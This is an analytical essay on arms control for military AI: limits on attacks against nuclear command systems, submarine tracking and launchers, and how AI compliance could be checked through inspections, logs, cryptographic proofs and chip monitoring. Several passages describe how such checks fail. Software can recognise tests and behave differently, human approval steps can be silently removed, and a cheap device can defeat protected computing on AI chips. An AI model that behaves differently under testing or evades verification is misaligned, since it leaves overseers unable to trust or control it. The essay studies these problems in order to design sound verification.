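Governments could begin by promising not to attack each other's NC3, in peacetime or in a conventional war. This would go further than Melanie Sisson's proposal, which would still let a person order such an attack. But many satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate the two more closely. A promise covering all of these systems would also protect much of an enemy's conventional war effort. A short list, perhaps limited to early-warning satellites and a few communication links,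 would be more practical. Each government would then have a reason to keep conventional traffic off the listed systems, because that would leave its rival less to gain from attacking them.

Such a promise would still let governments use AI throughout their own NC3, as Chris McGuire recommends in ChinaTalk. Using AI to find weaknesses in those systems would make governments safer even if a rival broke the promise.

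To limit submarine tracking, rivals could agree on areas where neither side follows the other's missile submarines or places sensors on the seabed. These areas would have to be large enough not to reveal where the submarines are. China's would probably include part of the South China Sea, where the United States and its allies want to operate freely. A narrower rule against following missile submarines for long periods after they leave port would interfere less with other naval work, but a crew might not know which kind of submarine it was following.

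Kimball also wants nuclear powers to stop relying on prompt retaliation. The United States is well placed to do this first, because its submarines could retaliate even if it lost every silo. It could keep the technical ability to launch on warning but stop planning to depend on it. Russia and China would find this harder while they feared American tracking, so limits on tracking and less reliance on prompt launch would support each other.

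The same fear complicates his proposal to freeze strategic launchers at current numbers. He estimates that the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 together. A freeze would stop an expensive build-up, but it would also prevent a state from adding launchers when a rival got better at finding them. Lieber and Press oppose reductions for a similar reason: cuts leave fewer targets while non-nuclear weapons that can hit them keep improving. A freeze would therefore be easier to accept if it also limited interceptors in orbit.

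Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign such an agreement, because only its rival would gain. But the leader also gains if a frightened rival stops planning to fire on a few minutes' warning.

Lieber and Press raise the harder objection that conventional forces need the same satellites, precise weapons and anti-submarine equipment that threaten nuclear forces, so the United States will build them anyway. They conclude that restraint might limit American options without doing much good. This is largely right for radar satellites, because no government will give up the ability to find tanks and air defences just because the same images might show a missile launcher. But thousands of interceptors in orbit would do little for an army in the field, and a navy can hunt attack submarines without following every missile submarine from its port. Limits on orbital interceptors and on trailing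 missile submarines would therefore weaken conventional forces least.

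## Can compliance be checked?

Radar can track interceptors in orbit, so a rival would soon notice if a government launched thousands more than it had agreed to. But radar and satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a drone's target. Governments have been checking weapons they can count for decades, but they have very little experience checking software.

### Why software resists inspection

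Inspectors could examine the program on a drone and record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint matches a year later, they know that the same program is on the drone that day, but not what the drone ran in between or what its crew will load when a war starts. The crew could keep a banned version on a memory stick.

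Inspecting the hardware may not show whether a weapon needs human approval to attack. A drone needs a camera, a computer and probably a radio either way, and the only difference may be a single setting. The US Air Force describes its new B-21 bomber, which will be able to carry nuclear weapons, as designed to fly with or without a crew.

Showing a rival the software would also reveal its weaknesses. Suppose a drone's recognition program mistakes a truck for a bus when the truck has a certain pattern painted on it. An enemy that could run the program thousands of times would find that pattern and paint it on its own trucks.

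Even full access to an AI system might not show whether a country is complying. AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data, so an expert can't simply read a system's file to find out what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet offer evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

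Inspectors could test the system instead, but software can recognise a test. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads, but the closest equivalent for a weapon is use in war.

### Why states keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the scarcity of arms control to a conflict between two requirements for monitoring. It must be likely enough to detect violations to deter them, but it must not reveal so much else that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

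If states can learn enough from spies and satellites to check compliance, they can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If they need inspectors, they can make an open deal as long as the visits expose few other secrets. Otherwise they make no deal, even if both sides would be better off with one.

In their model, a state will keep a limit without inspectors if:

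d(λ + q(1 − λ))S ≥ dλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and q is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. The work costs k. S is how much better off the two sides together are with the agreement than if it collapses, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the finished weapon than if caught. d is the weight a government gives to the next round, as in the detection threshold for reciprocal restraint.

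With hypothetical values of d = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 1 and k = 0.1, the rival needs an 88 per cent chance of detecting the work in each round to deter a state from cheating if the weapon would gain that state 10 units, and a 33 per cent chance if it would gain 5. If the gain is only 2 units, the state keeps the limit even when the rival has no chance of detecting the work, because the weapon does not justify the expense of building it and the loss of the agreement.

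The model assumes that a rival learns about a successful weapon immediately, because the owner wants to use the weapon as leverage in bargaining. This assumption suits a new missile better than software that a government is saving for a surprise attack. If success could also stay secret, the rival would need a better chance of detecting the weapon than these figures suggest.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The security office that had hidden the weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who studied it could learn how to reach him. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

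Britain opposed inspections between the world wars for a different reason. Its stocks of war material were so low that officials feared what France would think if it found out. A military may likewise have as much reason to hide weak AI from inspectors as to hide strong AI.

The negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty found a way to limit what inspectors learned. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors also had a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has built an equivalent that can tell a permitted targeting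 program from a banned one.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and a government that simply dislikes a limit can use secrecy as an excuse. The Soviet leadership decided in the mid-1980s that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A new leader may therefore judge the danger of admitting inspectors differently. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty from political change at home can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

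### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies create a conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. They measure how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The first measure is based on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. If military and civilian uses look alike, a rival needs closer inspection. If the technology is widely used, an inspection is likely to expose unrelated secrets.

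| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

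They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and rated 23 of the periods as strong support for their theory. But they did the rating themselves, and only five periods fell in the dead zone. One of those, biotechnology since 1953, did produce an agreement, though without any means of verification.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to end up in the dead zone because its military purpose is hidden in code and it has uses almost everywhere. This is persuasive for AI in general, but particular uses may be easier to limit. Nuclear launch systems, for example, have one narrow purpose, which by Vaynman and Volpe's theory should make inspections more acceptable. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives less reason to expect this, because those systems contain some of a state's most valuable secrets.

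States can also make a technology easier to distinguish. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Once Moscow moved its missiles into silos, American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets, which helped make the limits of the 1970s possible. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could identify those bombers.

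Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should limit what others do with AI instead of which systems they possess. A rival can see some actions without reading any code. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the rival can respond only after the damage is done.

### An inspector at a launch centre

If the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, they would have to agree on which systems to examine before inspecting each other's compliance. Su and colleagues note that the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers infrastructure for warning, planning, decisions and directing forces, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems.

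At a missile command post, an inspector could examine the consoles and watch a practice launch. That would probably show whether the crew has to act before a missile fires. But the president decides somewhere else, on advice that may come from software in another building. The hosts could also run the exercise on an old manual system and hide a second connection. A search thorough enough to rule that out would reveal how launch orders travel and how officers authenticate them, which no nuclear power would consider safe to show a rival.

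A government that secretly broke the rule would gain little, though. Automation might save a few minutes, which a state with missile submarines at sea doesn't need, and faulty software could start a war nobody wanted. A secret breach also wouldn't make the government's nuclear threats more credible, because its rival wouldn't know about the automation. The temptation to cheat is greatest for a government that has few weapons likely to survive an attack and expects its leaders to die in one.

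### An inspector at an air base

A ban on uncrewed nuclear delivery systems needs a careful definition, because every ballistic missile flies without a crew. The ban would presumably cover drones, boats and underwater vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, including Russia's Poseidon torpedo unless Moscow obtained an exemption.

This would be much easier to check than the launch decision. Nuclear weapons need guarded storage and special loading equipment, some of which satellites can see. Plutonium emits neutrons, and New START let inspectors use detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a nuclear cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. An American instrument on the launch tube identified the warhead, and a Soviet one detected it from a helicopter.

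The hosts could still move the weapons away beforehand, or put a crew on a normally uncrewed aircraft for the visit. Showing that an aircraft cannot carry a nuclear weapon is also harder than showing that it isn't carrying one now. Under New START, the United States altered 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, and Russia complained that it could not confirm that the change was permanent.

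Most nuclear powers would gain little from cheating, since they already have missiles and, in some cases, crewed bombers. A state that doubts its missiles could get through missile defences would gain more. Russia developed Poseidon largely because of American missile defences, so it would find a ban easier to accept alongside limits on interceptors in orbit.

### An inspector with a drone unit

Suppose an agreement requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. An inspector could visit the control station, count the operators, and watch an exercise in which 50 drones find practice targets and wait for permission to strike. If the unit had only two operators for those drones, the inspector would have good reason to doubt that they could approve strikes properly in a real battle.

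But after the inspector left, a technician could remove the human approval step from every drone with one update. An enemy might detect this in wartime by jamming the radio link and seeing whether the drones still attacked. Even then, an attack wouldn't prove that the step had been removed, because an operator might have approved it before losing contact. Some drones in Ukraine receive their orders through a long fibre-optic cable and send no radio signals, so radio silence doesn't prove autonomy either.

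Breaking this rule could bring a large military gain once an enemy starts jamming. A rival would therefore need a very high chance of detecting preparations, and it is hard to see how inspections could provide one.

### Methods that might help

The most reliable method is to limit hardware that a rival can see. Governments could restrict the number of large armed drones or where uncrewed boats may go. States have used counting rules and visible markings for decades with missiles, ships and bombers. This method would not work for small drones, which Ukraine alone builds by the million each year.

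Governments could physically separate AI systems from the network that carries nuclear launch orders. An inspector could check the separation by following the cables, without reading any data. If officers wanted AI to analyse warning data, engineers could supply the data through a one-way optical fibre, with only a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the AI system's end, so that the system could not send anything back through that fibre.

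Nuclear power stations and government agencies already use one-way links, so the engineering works, but rivals do not appear to have tested them for checking each other's launch systems. Information can also cross between separate networks. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls, probably on a memory stick, and an officer can always read an AI system's advice on one screen and type it into another.

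Tamper-evident logs could help after an incident. Each entry contains the digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to alter every later one. A government could send its rival the latest fingerprint each day without revealing any entries. After a disputed drone strike, it could show the rival the relevant part of the log, and the rival could check that nobody had rewritten it. Web browsers use similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates, but their use between rival militaries has only been proposed. The log would not show whether an entry was true when it was made, since a program could record a human approval that nobody gave.

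Cryptographers can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. Haochen Sun and colleagues did this in 2024 for a language model with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes per answer. A military could use such a proof to account for a past decision by a model on a drone, but it would reveal nothing about the drone's other programs.

Reciprocal demonstrations have a good precedent. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on their size. In 1990 both governments ratified the treaty containing that limit. In a similar demonstration of drones, visiting officers could choose which ones to test. If 10 out of 100 drones carried banned software and the visitors tested 10 at random, they would have a 67 per cent chance of picking at least one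 that carried it. They would detect the software only if it behaved during the test as it would in war. No public record shows the United States and China trying this with autonomous weapons.

Recent research focuses on large computing sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks. They include security features inside AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for staff who report violations. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

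*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks. In October 2025, however, researchers including teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with protected computing, and could be used to undermine a similar protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a government would have in its own data centres.

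It is easier to check where a chip is than what it is doing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to help customers confirm the location of their chips, but installing it was optional. Location checks, together with satellite images of large data centres, could help governments limit the training of the most powerful general models. But they would do little to enforce rules on launch procedures or on drones, whose software needs few chips to train.

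### Are unverifiable limits worthless?

Sceptics of arms control worry about how states respond to violations as well as whether they detect them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in July 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019.

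The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. This is a strong argument against relying on promises about every drone strike. It is a weaker argument against bans on capabilities that have little value, and states have kept such limits without inspectors.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, although they provided for no inspections. Spies could not detect a ship slightly over the weight limit, but the British Admiralty thought such a small violation would hardly matter. An extra battleship would have mattered, but it would have taken years to build and been difficult to hide.

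The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for verification. American officials thought their intelligence agencies would detect a serious violation, and missiles could do almost everything an orbiting bomb could, and do it better. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing one to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Such a weapon would destroy satellites more effectively than ordinary missiles, so the ban may be harder to keep now that a state could gain more by breaking it.

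The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons while the United States kept it, so a government should not assume that a rival sees the same value in a weapon as it does. A government considering a limit it cannot verify should therefore ask whether it would regret having complied if it later learned that its rival had cheated.

A government with secure retaliatory forces would not regret keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, because its rival's recklessness would not make its own software safer. It might deeply regret requiring human approval for every drone strike in a major war. But it could accept that rule for peacetime patrols, when jamming is less common and waiting for an operator usually does no harm. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even partly successful agreements can improve stability, and a rule that lasted only until a war began might prevent an accidental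 shot from starting one.
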